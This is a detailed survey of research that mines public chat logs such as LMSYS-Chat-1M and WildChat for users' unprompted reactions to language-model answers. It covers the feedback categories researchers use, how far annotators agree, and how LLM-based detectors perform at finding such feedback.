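# Naturally occurring feedback in large public logs of conversations with language models

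## Feedback in ordinary conversation and the public logs that record it

Naturally occurring feedback is what people write, without being asked, about an answer a language model has just given them. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that produces text in reply to text. Users often object to an answer, repeat a request, ask for something that was missing or say thanks. In 2023 and 2024, two research groups each published a log of about a million such conversations. Other researchers have since searched these logs for users' reactions to learn where models fail and to train better ones, though they disagree about how much the training helps.

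An invented conversation shows what they look for. A tenant asks a chatbot for a short email asking her landlord to repair the boiler. The chatbot drafts one about a leaking radiator. "No, it's the boiler, not the radiator," she writes, and the next draft names the right appliance but is a full page long. She rephrases her first request, writing, "I need a short email to my landlord about fixing the boiler." This time the draft is four sentences long. It gives no date, so she asks, "By when should he reply?" and the chatbot adds a deadline of Friday. She answers, "Perfect, thank you." Each of her four messages after the initial request reacts to the chatbot's previous answer.

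### What counts as feedback, and why researchers want it

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, define feedback as any part of a user's message that refers to any part of the model's last answer. They count only reactions that are explicit in the text, which they sort into five categories. If the tenant had moved straight from the radiator email to a question about train times, her second message would not count, even if she had been annoyed. Other researchers, including Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, call the same thing implicit feedback. Both groups separate a reaction's polarity (positive or negative) from its content (what the user says was wrong or wanted). "No, it's the boiler" has negative polarity, and its content is enough to correct the email.

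A thumbs-down button under the radiator email would have recorded the polarity and lost the boiler. Paid ratings, the usual raw material for training, come from people hired to score or rank answers, often answers to questions they never had themselves. A system can also ask users outright what went wrong, as the 2019 Self-Feeding Chatbot did when it estimated that someone was dissatisfied, but Liu and colleagues point out that such questions can disrupt the conversation. The tenant's complaint needed no button, fee or question. She had her own reason to make it, since a correction gets her a better email. (Thanking the chatbot gets her nothing, which is how Don-Yehiya and colleagues explain why praise is rarer than complaint.)

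Low cost is a large part of the appeal of naturally occurring feedback. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) cites an estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on human preference data for its Llama 2 models, and Meta did not share the data. Feedback in conversations costs nothing extra to produce, grows with use, and comes from people with a stake in the answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues add that it is based on the user's own words, so anyone can check a detected complaint against the text, which is harder to do with a score generated by another model. This feedback is harder to control, however, because users don't follow written guidelines as hired raters do, and they may be mistaken, joking, or asking for something the model should refuse.

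### LMSYS-Chat-1M

The first of the two large logs, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), comes from LMSYS, a research group centred on the University of California, Berkeley. It contains one million conversations that visitors to the group's website held with 25 models between April and August 2023. The site was free and required no registration, and visitors consented by accepting its terms of use. The researchers tried to remove conversations with personal information but otherwise left the text raw. They kept unsafe conversations, deliberately kept duplicates and low-quality material, and attached the output of OpenAI's moderation tool to every message. Scripts seem to have submitted some clusters of near-identical prompts in batches. Anyone who wants the data must first accept a licence agreement.

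According to the dataset paper, this log mixes conversations from three interfaces: chat with a single model, a "battle" between two random anonymous models, and a side-by-side view of two models that the user picked. Liu and colleagues instead describe the whole log as comparison data, in which a user asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and ranks them. If that were so, the feedback would be harder to read, because both models in a comparison receive the same message, and "No, it's the boiler, not the radiator" may suit one answer and make no sense as a reply to the other. Zheng and colleagues give no breakdown by interface. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) note in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* that the release does not tag battles and direct chats, so nobody can recover a breakdown from the records.

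Single-model chat very probably supplies most of the log, though its share can only be roughly estimated. Vicuna-13B, a version of the site's default model, accounts for 490,712 of the million conversations, and a random draw among some twenty models would hardly give one of them half the traffic. LMSYS also counted about 53,000 votes in the first three months of Chatbot Arena, its comparison service. At that rate, five months would bring fewer than 90,000 votes, or fewer than 180,000 conversations, since each vote covers two. The actual number of comparison conversations is higher because some users leave without voting. Single-model chat probably makes up an even larger share of the longer conversations: the 33,000 Arena conversations that LMSYS released with votes average 1.2 exchanges (a user message and its answer), against 2.0 for the full log. Liu and colleagues' broader point that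 people came to the site to evaluate models is better supported: Zheng and colleagues write that most of their users were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models.

The million conversations do not include the votes, so researchers have only a user's next message as evidence of what the user thought of an answer.

### WildChat

For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues, a team mostly from Cornell University and the Allen Institute for AI, put two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a hosting service for AI demonstrations. One ran OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4. Visitors could use them for free, without an account, in exchange for their transcripts. They first had to agree to a general statement on data collection and sharing, then to a pop-up that read, "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared." *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) singles out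 the pop-up as the clearer of the two.

Collection ran from April 9, 2023 to the end of April 2024, with a gap in the GPT-4 service from July to October 2023 because the money for it ran out. The server stored each exchange separately, so the researchers reconstructed conversations by matching earlier text, IP addresses and browser details. They used automatic tools in ten languages to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details. They also replaced IP addresses with coded versions, which others can still use to guess which conversations share a user. They released the log under one of the Allen Institute's ImpACT licences.

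Zhao and colleagues measured LMSYS-Chat-1M alongside their own log, and most of the figures below come from that comparison. The model shares come from the two dataset papers. Tokens are the word fragments that models process and generate.

| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 |
| Users, counted by internet address | 210,479 | 204,736 |
| Models | 25; Vicuna-13B has 49% of conversations | GPT-3.5 Turbo about 76%, GPT-4 about 24% |
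| Exchanges per conversation (mean) | 2.02 | 2.54 |
| Tokens per user message (mean) | 70 | 296 |
| Tokens per answer (mean) | 216 | 441 |
| Languages | 65 | 68 |
| Share of text in English | 78% | 53% |

(Zheng and colleagues count 154 languages in their own log. Zhao and colleagues leave out languages that appear in only a handful of messages.)

The two logs differ most in the length of users' messages. WildChat's are more than four times as long on average, although a minority of very long messages pulls the average up. The tasks also differ. Coding and software dominate the topics in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while a classifier labelled 62% of a sample of WildChat's English opening messages as creative writing or writing help. Liu and colleagues conclude that WildChat more closely reflects what people need from a chatbot, and that LMSYS-Chat-1M holds more edge cases and ill-defined tasks. Neither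 log is a representative sample of the public. Zhao and colleagues expect an excess of people from the IT world and from the Reddit forums where links to their service circulated.

### ShareLM and the newer logs

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*, merged existing datasets into one format and added a browser extension through which people can donate their own chats. The extension records conversations on supported sites, holds them on the user's machine for 24 hours so the user can delete any of them, then uploads the rest to a server that removes personal details. Users can also rate whole conversations or, on some sites, single answers with a thumb up or down. At publication the collection held over 2.3 million conversations with more than 40 models. It has since gained donated chats with commercial services, and *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own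 Words?* (2026) picks out those with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude by their web addresses.

WildChat and the Chatbot Arena data are the two big components of ShareLM, so results on ShareLM are not independent of results on those logs. This affects how to interpret *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), which draws its real-world feedback from ShareLM.

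A larger version of WildChat, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 and adds newer OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and o1. According to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), it is released under ODC-By, an open licence. The publishers held back 1.54 million conversations that they classed as toxic, so the version most people can download has 3.2 million. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini together account for 90% of the conversations. That looks too high, because the same analysis finds that about 759,000 conversations had already appeared in the first WildChat, before either model existed, which limits the two models' share to three quarters at most.

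The new material is also less conversational than its size suggests. The same researchers had about 1.02 million conversations after removing duplicates, non-English conversations and those already in the first WildChat. A filter for repeated phrases cut these to 248,000. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* reports huge late spikes in daily conversations and new addresses, and uses only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of the apparently non-conversational activity. This cutoff also removes much of the traffic with the newer models, which is what feedback researchers lack.

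ShareChat, another recent log, collects conversations that users made public. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) counts 129,584 of them up to October 2025: 94,086 from ChatGPT, most of the others from Perplexity, Grok and Gemini, and 911 from Claude. These chats are unlikely to be typical, because people choose to share the ones they think are worth showing to others.

### Which answers can receive feedback

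A conversation with one question and one answer cannot contain feedback, because the user never writes again. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore dropped these conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and kept 334,319, a third of the log. In the first WildChat, the user wrote at least two messages in about 41% of conversations.

No user message follows the last answer in a conversation, however long the conversation is. The English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M that Zeng and colleagues audited has 1,498,473 answers in 777,453 conversations, so a user's message follows only 48% of the answers. The same calculation for WildChat gives 61%. The logs don't show how users reacted to the remaining answers. If the tenant had closed the page after the full-page draft, she might have given up on the chatbot, or she might have shortened the email herself and sent it.

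The two main logs are also limited by their age. Most of their answers come from Vicuna, GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models of 2023 and early 2024, now several generations old. Zheng and colleagues suggest keeping the users' prompts from their log and having better models write new answers. This only partly works for feedback, because a current model might never make the mistake a user complained about, such as the one about a radiator in the tenant's conversation. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite the old answers, partly because no logs existed for newer models, and they call the difficulty of gathering user data a challenge for the whole line of research.

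### Terms for training and testing

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains an existing model further to reproduce given answers, can use a log without using the feedback in it. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on WildChat conversations, and it scored slightly above Meta's own chat version on one test, 6.35 against 6.26 out of 10. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a similar model, which scored 3.95 before training, separately on two selections from their log. Conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models raised its score to 6.03, while conversations with open models, selected by users' votes, raised it to 5.86. The second selection was smaller, which makes the comparison imperfect, but the results suggest that training on good answers from a strong model can help as much as training on weaker models' answers that users approved. Any claim that feedback improved a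 model therefore has to rule out the possibility that the improvement came from the quality of the answers alone.

A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. The tenant's first complaint yields one, with the radiator email as the worse answer and the corrected draft as the better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs by making the better answer more likely relative to the worse. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only single answers marked good or bad, so it could use the final thank-you alone. A reward model is a separate model that learns to score answers by how much people are expected to like them. Reinforcement learning can then adjust the chatbot towards answers with high scores. Data is off-policy when the answers were written by a different model from the one being trained, and nearly everything in the public logs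 is off-policy for anyone training a model today.

Researchers usually check whether training helped by using an LLM judge, a language model that scores an answer or picks the better of two. Judges are cheap, and LMSYS found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters over 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. Judges also have known biases, such as favoring longer answers. Results can also depend on whether the judge scores answers separately or compares them. The WildChat-trained model scored higher than Meta's chat version but lost to it more often than it won when the judge compared their answers directly.

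Four benchmarks, all of which use LLM judges, recur in this research.

- MT-Bench, as *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes it, has 80 questions with follow-ups, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and roleplay. Its designers wrote them by hand.
- AlpacaEval 2 has 805 single instructions. The judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and a statistical correction offsets the preference for length.
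- Arena-Hard began as 200 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena users, which Zheng and colleagues chose because three models all rated them highly as test questions. Version 2.0, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues use in their 2026 experiments, has 500 hard prompts, many of them on software or maths, and 250 creative writing requests.
- WildBench takes its tasks from WildChat users and is the closest of the four to everyday use. Zhao and colleagues kept 14,743 conversations out of the public log for it, so that a model trained on the log would not already have seen the test. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no such protection: its authors warn that it may contain MT-Bench questions.

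## How user reactions are classified

Anyone who trains a model on users' messages must first decide which of them count as feedback, and of what kind. Three research groups have published schemes for this. One sorts messages by how the user responds to the last answer, another by whether the user seems satisfied, and the third by whether the user and the model understand each other. The schemes mostly agree on plain complaints but disagree about requests for more, which are common.

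### The five categories

Don-Yehiya and colleagues use four negative categories and one positive:

- Repeat or rephrase: the user makes the last request again, in the same or different words.
- Make aware with correction: the user points out that the answer is wrong and explains the mistake or how to fix it ("No, I wanted...").
- Make aware without correction: the user points out that the answer is wrong and adds nothing else ("That's incorrect").
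- Ask for clarification: the user asks for something that the last answer should have contained but didn't ("Can you provide a code solution for this?").
- Positive: the user confirms that the model did a good job, or thanks it.

The scheme is simple so that annotators don't have to guess at a user's mood. Praise is usually easy to recognize from words like "great!" or "ty". Complaints vary more, so they have four categories. Repeated requests are the hardest to spot. On its own, "I need a short email to my landlord about fixing the boiler" looks like the start of a conversation, and only the user's earlier messages show that it is a reaction.

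The negative categories come from *Learning From Free-Text Human Feedback* (Petrak, Moosavi and colleagues, 2023), which studies what people write after a dialogue system makes an error. Petrak and colleagues read 1,200 dialogues from six older datasets, some between a person and a program and some between two people, and looked for errors and the replies that followed. They found five patterns. Four became the negative categories above. In the fifth, "ignore and continue", the user lets the error pass ("Okay. Let's leave it like that"). Don-Yehiya and colleagues dropped this pattern because it contains no feedback. Recognising it also requires the error in the previous answer to be marked, and they had no such annotations for LMSYS-Chat-1M. They added the positive category.

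The dropped pattern, in which users ignore an error, may cover many failures, so an answer that drew no complaint was not necessarily a good one. In a second round, Petrak and colleagues searched the datasets for sentences resembling known complaints, then labelled some dialogues that the search had picked out and some that it had passed over. Users ignored 8 of the 130 errors in the dialogues it had picked out and 42 of the 58 in those it had passed over. Most of those 58 errors came from the Self-Feeding Chatbot, a far weaker system than the models in the public logs, so the rate may not apply to them.

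Don-Yehiya and colleagues adopted the category "Ask for clarification" from Petrak and colleagues but changed its meaning. Petrak and colleagues had used it for doubt, as in "Are you sure?" Don-Yehiya and colleagues use it for requests for missing information, and treat it as the mildest negative category because asking for more implies that the answer was on the right track. They gave this definition to their human annotators, but the prompt for their automatic labeller kept the older wording about doubt.

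### Satisfaction and dissatisfaction

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang et al., 2024) labels messages in WildChat as SAT if the user expresses satisfaction and DSAT if the user expresses dissatisfaction, using nine criteria for each. It adapts these criteria from SPUR, an earlier method in which GPT-4 listed typical signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction from conversations that users had rated with a thumb up or down. The last column of the table gives each criterion's share of the SAT or DSAT labels that human annotators assigned in a sample of 50 conversations.

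| | Criterion | What the user does | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Praise | Uses words like "excellent", or emojis | 30% |
| | Gratitude | Thanks or compliments the model | 20% |
| | Getting There | Finds the answer better or partly good, but not yet right | 18% |
| | Acknowledgment | Confirms understanding or agreement | 16% |
| | Compliance | Follows the model's suggestions | 5% |
| | Humor | Jokes with the model or challenges it in a friendly way | 4% |
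| | Learning | Shows curiosity and learns something | 3% |
| | Positive Closure | Ends on a good note without asking for more | 3% |
| | Personal Details | Shares personal details or opinions when satisfied | 2% |
| DSAT | Revision | Asks for a revised answer, or keeps asking similar questions | 50% |
| | Factual Error | Points out a mistake or contradiction | 19% |
| | Negative Feedback | Expresses frustration, annoyance or anger | 10% |
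| | Style | Wants a different format, tone or length | 7% |
| | Insufficient Detail | Wants more specific or useful information | 6% |
| | Unrealistic Expectation | Wants something the model can't do and won't accept its limits | 5% |
| | Ignored | Implies that the answer missed the request entirely | 4% |
| | No Engagement | Doesn't respond to the model's questions or suggestions | 0.2% |
| | Lower Quality | Finds the service worse than before, or than other tools | 0% |

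These criteria are more specific about the reason for a complaint than the five categories are, since they separate a wrong fact from an unwelcome style. But half of the DSAT labels are Revision, which combines asking for a change with repeating a question, two reactions that Don-Yehiya and colleagues classify separately.

Some criteria also include behavior that isn't an explicit reaction to the answer. A user may follow the model's advice or make a joke without commenting on the answer's quality, and under No Engagement, the lack of a response counts as a bad sign. Annotators seldom used these criteria, so this matters less. Compliance, Humor and Personal Details together make up about a tenth of the SAT labels.

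A message can receive several labels, including both satisfaction (SAT) and dissatisfaction (DSAT) labels. It also receives one separate label for its role in the conversation: feedback, refinement of an unclear instruction, new topic, or continuation.

### Grounding acts

The third scheme comes from Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*. Grounding is a term from the study of language for the process by which people in a conversation make sure they understand each other. Shaikh and colleagues label messages from both users and models, and users' messages fall into seven acts. Three of them show that the conversation is advancing:

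- Next turn: the user makes whatever move one would expect next.
- Acknowledge: the user signals understanding ("I see").
- Follow-up: the user builds on the last answer ("Can you make it longer?").

A fourth act, clarify, shows that understanding is uncertain ("What did you mean by that?"). The other three address a misunderstanding:

- Repair: the user corrects it directly ("I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python").
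- Reformulate: the user puts the same request in other words.
- Restart: the user opens a new conversation within 30 minutes and repairs or reformulates the earlier request there.

(There is also an eighth act, overresponse, for messages that give more than the other side asked for. Models do this constantly and users almost never.)

Liu and colleagues write that five of these seven acts can be mapped onto the five feedback categories, and that next turns and follow-ups are not feedback. They specify only one match, between reformulating and rephrasing. Repair fits "make aware with correction" well enough, and clarify fits "ask for clarification". Acknowledge is the closest act to positive feedback, although a user who says "I see" is expressing understanding and not necessarily approval.

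The remaining two categories are restart and "make aware without correction". The second, such as a bare "That's incorrect", has no obvious place among the grounding acts, because a repair has to include the correction. A restart is a rephrased request in a new conversation, so examining conversations one at a time will miss it. Shaikh and colleagues found that restarts made up 10.7% of sessions among WildChat users with more than one conversation.

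### One conversation under three schemes

Applying the published definitions to the tenant's four reactions gives these labels:

| Message | Five categories | SAT and DSAT criteria | Grounding act |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, it's the boiler, not the radiator" | Make aware with correction | Factual Error | Repair |
| "I need a short email to my landlord about fixing the boiler" | Repeat or rephrase | Revision, Style | Reformulate |
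| "By when should he reply?" | Ask for clarification | Insufficient Detail, or none | Follow-up |
| "Perfect, thank you" | Positive | Praise, Gratitude, Positive Closure | Acknowledge |

The main disagreement is over the question about the deadline. It is negative feedback under the five categories, because the draft lacked a date the tenant needed, but classified as a follow-up it is a sign of success, because she has understood the draft and is building on it. "Can you make it longer?" can also be classified either way. Shaikh and colleagues give it as an example of a conversation that is advancing, but an annotator using the DSAT criteria would probably choose Revision or Style. Even Liu and colleagues, who exclude follow-ups, open their paper with "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as an example of feedback. How much negative feedback a log seems to contain therefore depends partly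 on how researchers classify such requests.

### Hard cases

Whether a message counts as "ask for clarification" depends on what the user expected from the last answer, which the text often doesn't reveal. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user wrote that they wanted to know how the model worked, received a general explanation, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The automatic labeller marked this as a request for clarification, while the human annotation treated it as a new request. The researchers concede that the question could mean the first answer left something out.

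A change of mind is also hard to tell from a correction. Suppose the tenant had replied to the Friday deadline with "Actually, make it Monday." She had never given a date, so Friday was a reasonable choice, but her message would probably get the same labels as a complaint about a real mistake ("make aware with correction", Revision and repair). Shi and colleagues' refinement label comes closest to marking the difference, since it covers instructions that the user left unclear.

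Annotators face a similar problem when a user explains what an earlier word meant. In their instructions for automatic labelling, Liu and colleagues give "By house, I mean apartments, not condo" as an example of rephrasing. Shaikh and colleagues call the JavaScript message a repair, though it has almost the same form. In both cases a reader would need the original request to tell whether the model misread it or the user left something out.

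Some messages contain both praise and a complaint. Liu and colleagues quote one: "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step". They allow only one label per message, so they use an order of priority for messages that fit several negative categories:

1. make aware with correction
2. make aware without correction
3. ask for clarification
4. repeat or rephrase

The order is meant to keep the most informative label, but it doesn't always do so. "That's wrong, and by when should he reply?" would be labelled "make aware without correction", although the question about the date is more useful. The rule also excludes any overlap between positive and negative labels, so it doesn't settle how to label the message about step 17. These problems affect few messages, since only 5 of the 443 that Liu and colleagues labelled fit more than one category.

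The other two groups that label feedback have less trouble with messages that combine praise and a request. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mark passages within a message, so they can label each part separately. Shi and colleagues allow labels from both lists, and their Getting There criterion covers users who are only partly satisfied.

### How far human annotators agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between two annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If *p* is the share of cases on which the annotators agree and *c* is the share expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If *c* is 0.5, a kappa of 0.65 means that the annotators agreed on 82.5% of cases.

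In the first study of the five categories, one of the researchers labelled the conversations and a second annotator relabelled 68 of them. Their agreement on whether feedback was present had a kappa of 0.65. When both found the same piece of feedback, they chose the same category 79% of the time. The 79% excludes feedback that only one of them noticed, so it somewhat overstates the categories' reliability.

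In Liu and colleagues' study, two of the authors each labelled about 54 conversations. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 for feedback against no feedback, 0.74 for positive, negative or none, and 0.60 for the five categories plus none. Kappa can rise when annotators also have to separate positive from negative feedback if they almost never confuse the two, because observed agreement barely changes while the agreement expected by chance falls. The drop to 0.60 shows that the types of complaint are harder to tell apart.

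Shi and colleagues found a similar contrast, with a kappa of 0.70 for SAT and 0.54 for DSAT, when at least two of their four annotators labelled each of the 50 conversations. Shaikh and colleagues report 0.71 for the grounding acts in 30 dialogues, but this figure isn't comparable with the others because the annotators had first discussed their disagreements and relabelled the messages. Much of their early disagreement was over whether a message was a clarification or a follow-up.

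All of these samples are small, and none of the researchers could ask the users what they had meant. The figures therefore measure how consistently outsiders read the messages, not how accurately. Disagreement between annotators also limits how well anyone can test an automatic labeller, because a program that matched one annotator perfectly would still differ from the other.

### What each category offers for training

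A positive message marks the previous answer as one to imitate, through supervised fine-tuning or KTO.

"Make aware with correction" is the most informative negative category, because the user both rejects the answer and says what a better one needs. In "make aware without correction", the user only says that the answer is bad. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used only these two categories as bad examples for KTO, because they assumed these were the clearest signs of failure.

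A rephrased request can produce a preference pair, because the answers before and after it respond to nearly the same request. The tenant's full-page draft and her four-sentence draft make such a pair. This only works if the second answer is better, which is far from certain. In WildChat, Shaikh and colleagues found a 12% chance that a user's first message addresses a misunderstanding and, when it does, a 30% chance that the next one does too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mention DPO as an option for rephrased requests but didn't try it, since it would have used only one of their categories.

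Requests for clarification are harder to use. If a draft is fine apart from a missing date, marking it as bad would penalise the parts that were right, and marking it as good would ignore the gap. One option is to use the content of the request to write a better answer. Shi and colleagues do this for dissatisfied messages in general, using GPT-4 to summarise what the user wanted and a model to write a new answer to fit.

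In the version of the data where GPT-4 writes the preferred answer, the answer that drew the complaint becomes the rejected one, whichever DSAT criterion the user's message met. This is risky for the Unrealistic Expectation criterion. If a user refuses to accept that a chatbot can't phone the landlord, the model could learn to avoid the answer that honestly explained this limit.

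## Detecting feedback automatically

A million conversations are too many to label by hand, so researchers use a language model. They prompt it with a conversation and a description of each kind of feedback, then extract the labels from its reply with a script. These detectors make many mistakes, and the number depends on both the detector and the messages researchers test it on.

### The first pipeline

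Don-Yehiya and colleagues built a pipeline for their five categories and ran it on LMSYS-Chat-1M. It has four steps:

1. A script drops every conversation with only one user message.
2. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, receives each remaining conversation. The prompt defines the five categories in a sentence each, with a short example phrase.
3. The model replies in JSON, a text format that programs can easily read. Each entry holds a category and the user's exact words. If the model finds nothing, it returns "No Feedback".
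4. The script discards any entry that lacks one of these two fields, names a category outside the five, or quotes words that appear in none of the user's messages.

For the tenant's first complaint, a correct entry would look like this:

```
{"User Response Pattern": "Make Aware with Correction",
 "User Response Text": "No, it's the boiler, not the radiator"}
```

The fourth step removes quotes that the model made up, but not real quotes that it labeled wrongly. As described, it would accept a quote from the user's opening message, which can't be feedback because it comes before any response.

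The researchers chose Mixtral after also trying Yi-34B-Chat and GPT-3.5. Mixtral took about ten seconds per conversation on one graphics processor, or roughly 39 days for the whole log. They left worked examples out of the prompt because these seemed to confuse the model, probably because it had trouble separating one long conversation from the next.

The researchers tested the pipeline by comparing its output with their hand labels for the first 300 multi-turn conversations. They counted a detected passage as correct if it lay entirely within a passage that the human annotator had marked and was at least half as long. The annotator had marked 101 pieces of feedback. The pipeline returned 134, of which 58 were correct, giving a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 0.58. (The recall is slightly above 58/101 because the researchers estimated it by repeatedly resampling the data.) When the category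 also had to match, only 38 were correct, and precision fell to 0.28 and recall to 0.38.

The rule can reject a quote for including extra words. If the annotator marked "thank you" and the model returned "Perfect, thank you", this would count as both a false alarm and a miss. Some of the other false alarms are debatable, like the user's question about running the model at home. The pipeline is therefore probably somewhat better than its scores. But the scores cover only English, while the pipeline ran on the whole log.

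Its mistakes were also uneven across categories. Among the passages it found, it never confused praise with a complaint. But it never used the category "make aware without correction", although the annotator had found 13 cases of it.

### Changing the prompt

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried three other prompts. One dropped the categories and asked for any text that showed how satisfied the user was, with a rating from 1 to 5. None of the 693 passages the model returned matched a human label. The strict rule on long quotes may have contributed, but the researchers looked at some of the passages and found them useless. Many were the user's original request. The prompt apparently needs to describe what feedback looks like, at least for a model of Mixtral's generation.

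The second prompt kept only two categories, "repeat or rephrase" and "positive". Half of the positive cases the model returned were correct. For rephrasing, 43% of the passages matched but only 17% also had the right category, because the model repeatedly added new categories such as "Asking for Assistance".

In the third, the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence in each label so that they could discard the doubtful ones. Over 96% of the ratings were 5 out of 5. Most of the lower ratings went to "No Feedback" entries or invented quotes that the script would have removed anyway.

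### A prompt with worked examples

Liu and colleagues kept the categories and switched to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They prompt the model to act as a human annotator. The prompt includes sample messages that do and don't fit each category, followed by four worked examples. The model must label every user message after the first, even those without feedback.

They used GPT-4o-mini to compare this prompt with the earlier one on two test sets. The sparse set reuses the first study's labels. Each item is a short excerpt (a request, an answer and the user's next message), and the last message is always feedback. The dense set contains whole conversations in which the researchers labelled every message, so the model also has to recognise messages that aren't feedback. The first four rows of the table give precision and recall, in that order, and all figures are percentages.

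| | Sparse, earlier prompt | Sparse, new prompt | Dense, earlier prompt | Dense, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 80 / 37 | 69 / 56 | 19 / 70 | 30 / 58 |
| Positive | 67 / 50 | 63 / 56 | 70 / 100 | 26 / 32 |
| No feedback | 25 / 70 | 53 / 67 | 70 / 17 | 80 / 55 |
| Any feedback (binary test) | 84 / 45 | 100 / 69 | 76 / 27 | 61 / 36 |
| Accuracy, feedback or none | 41.4 | 81.1 | 31.5 | 41.6 |
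| Accuracy, positive, negative or none | 45.3 | 60.2 | 30.1 | 55.4 |
| Accuracy, all five categories or none | 43.2 | 47.4 | 22.3 | 49.0 |

The new prompt is more accurate in every comparison, but some of the gains are smaller than they look. On the sparse set, binary accuracy nearly doubles, from 41.4% to 81.1%, partly because of how it is scored. Correctly unlabelled messages make up 39% of the new prompt's items, while the earlier prompt gets no credit for any. Recall is a fairer comparison because it covers the same 107 pieces of feedback for both prompts, and it rises from 45% to 69%. The perfect precision means little on a set where the last message is always feedback. The figures for praise are based on very few messages, probably just seven for the earlier prompt's 100% recall on the dense set.

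### Why the dense scores don't add up

On the dense set, the new prompt scores 41.6% for telling feedback from no feedback and 55.4% for the harder task of also separating positive from negative. A single set of labels can't produce both figures, because merging positive and negative into "feedback" can't lower the accuracy. Every label that was right stays right, and any complaint that the detector took for praise becomes right too. The earlier prompt's scores on the sparse set have the same problem (41.4% and 45.3%).

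The paper doesn't explain this, but its detailed results show that the two scores come from different collections of messages. In the binary results, 67% of all messages are real feedback (24% that the detector found and 43% that it missed). The three-way results include averages weighted by class size, which imply that about 75% of the messages had no feedback. The same calculation gives more than 3,000 scored messages, although the researchers had labelled only 443. Perhaps they pooled several runs, but that alone wouldn't change the proportions.

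This matters because the two collections lead to opposite conclusions about the detector. Merging the three-way results gives a binary accuracy of about 56%, a precision of about 30% and a recall of about 59%, which means the detector finds most of the feedback but raises more than two false alarms for every real case it finds. The published binary results have a precision of 61% and a recall of 36%, so most of what the detector flags is real, but it misses nearly two thirds of the feedback. It isn't clear which set of results is closer to the truth. Liu and colleagues used their hand labels rather than the detector to study how feedback changes over a conversation, because the detector's accuracy varies between categories.

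### SPUR and WildFeedback

The detectors above use categories that people wrote, but GPT-4 generated the SAT and DSAT criteria through SPUR, a method that Lin, Neville and colleagues published in 2024. They prompted GPT-4 repeatedly with the thumb-rated conversations until it had produced a general list of criteria for each label. Researchers can then use these lists to score user satisfaction in new, unrated conversations.

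For WildFeedback, Shi and colleagues applied slightly modified criteria to single messages because they needed to know which answer had caused the dissatisfaction. They gave GPT-4o one long prompt containing the nine SAT and nine DSAT definitions and a whole conversation. For each exchange, GPT-4o briefly summarizes the user's message, then labels its topic, purpose, relation to the previous exchange, and any satisfaction or dissatisfaction.

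The reference set for testing GPT-4o is the 50 hand-labelled conversations, with over 500 messages, after the annotators had settled their disagreements. GPT-4o's labels compare with it as follows:

| | Precision | Recall | Kappa, GPT-4o and reference | Kappa between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 73.2% | 73.6% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| DSAT | 83.3% | 48.4% | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Shi and colleagues describe the model's agreement with humans as similar to that between humans. The kappas support this, although the comparison is a little loose because the annotators' kappa dates from before they settled their disagreements. But the kappas don't show which kind of error GPT-4o makes more often. It is usually right when it labels a message as dissatisfied, yet it misses just over half of the dissatisfied messages.

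Precision may also be lower across the whole log than in the sample. The published figures imply that GPT-4o labelled about 17% of the messages in the sample as dissatisfied, against about 4% in all of WildChat's multi-turn conversations, so the sample evidently had a much higher share of complaints. When real complaints are rarer, false alarms usually make up a larger share of what a detector finds.

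### Detectors from 2026

Newer detectors use stronger models, but few of the published checks measure both precision and recall. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to sort WildChat messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to clear satisfaction. They first tried a three-level version and inspected 200 of its labels. They call its accuracy on positive and negative messages high but give no figure. Of the messages it labelled neutral, 86% were new requests, and the rest were follow-up questions that might carry some feedback.

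The five-level prompt instructs the model to rely on strong evidence and to choose neutral when in doubt. But if a message is unclear, the prompt also lets the model judge the chatbot's answer for itself, marking a good one as positive and a bad one as negative. Such labels record the model's opinion and aren't supported by anything the user wrote. A later step also relabels neutral messages as positive if they closely resemble a nearby message with positive feedback. This added 12,310 positive labels, based on a check of 20 cases, of which 90% seemed right.

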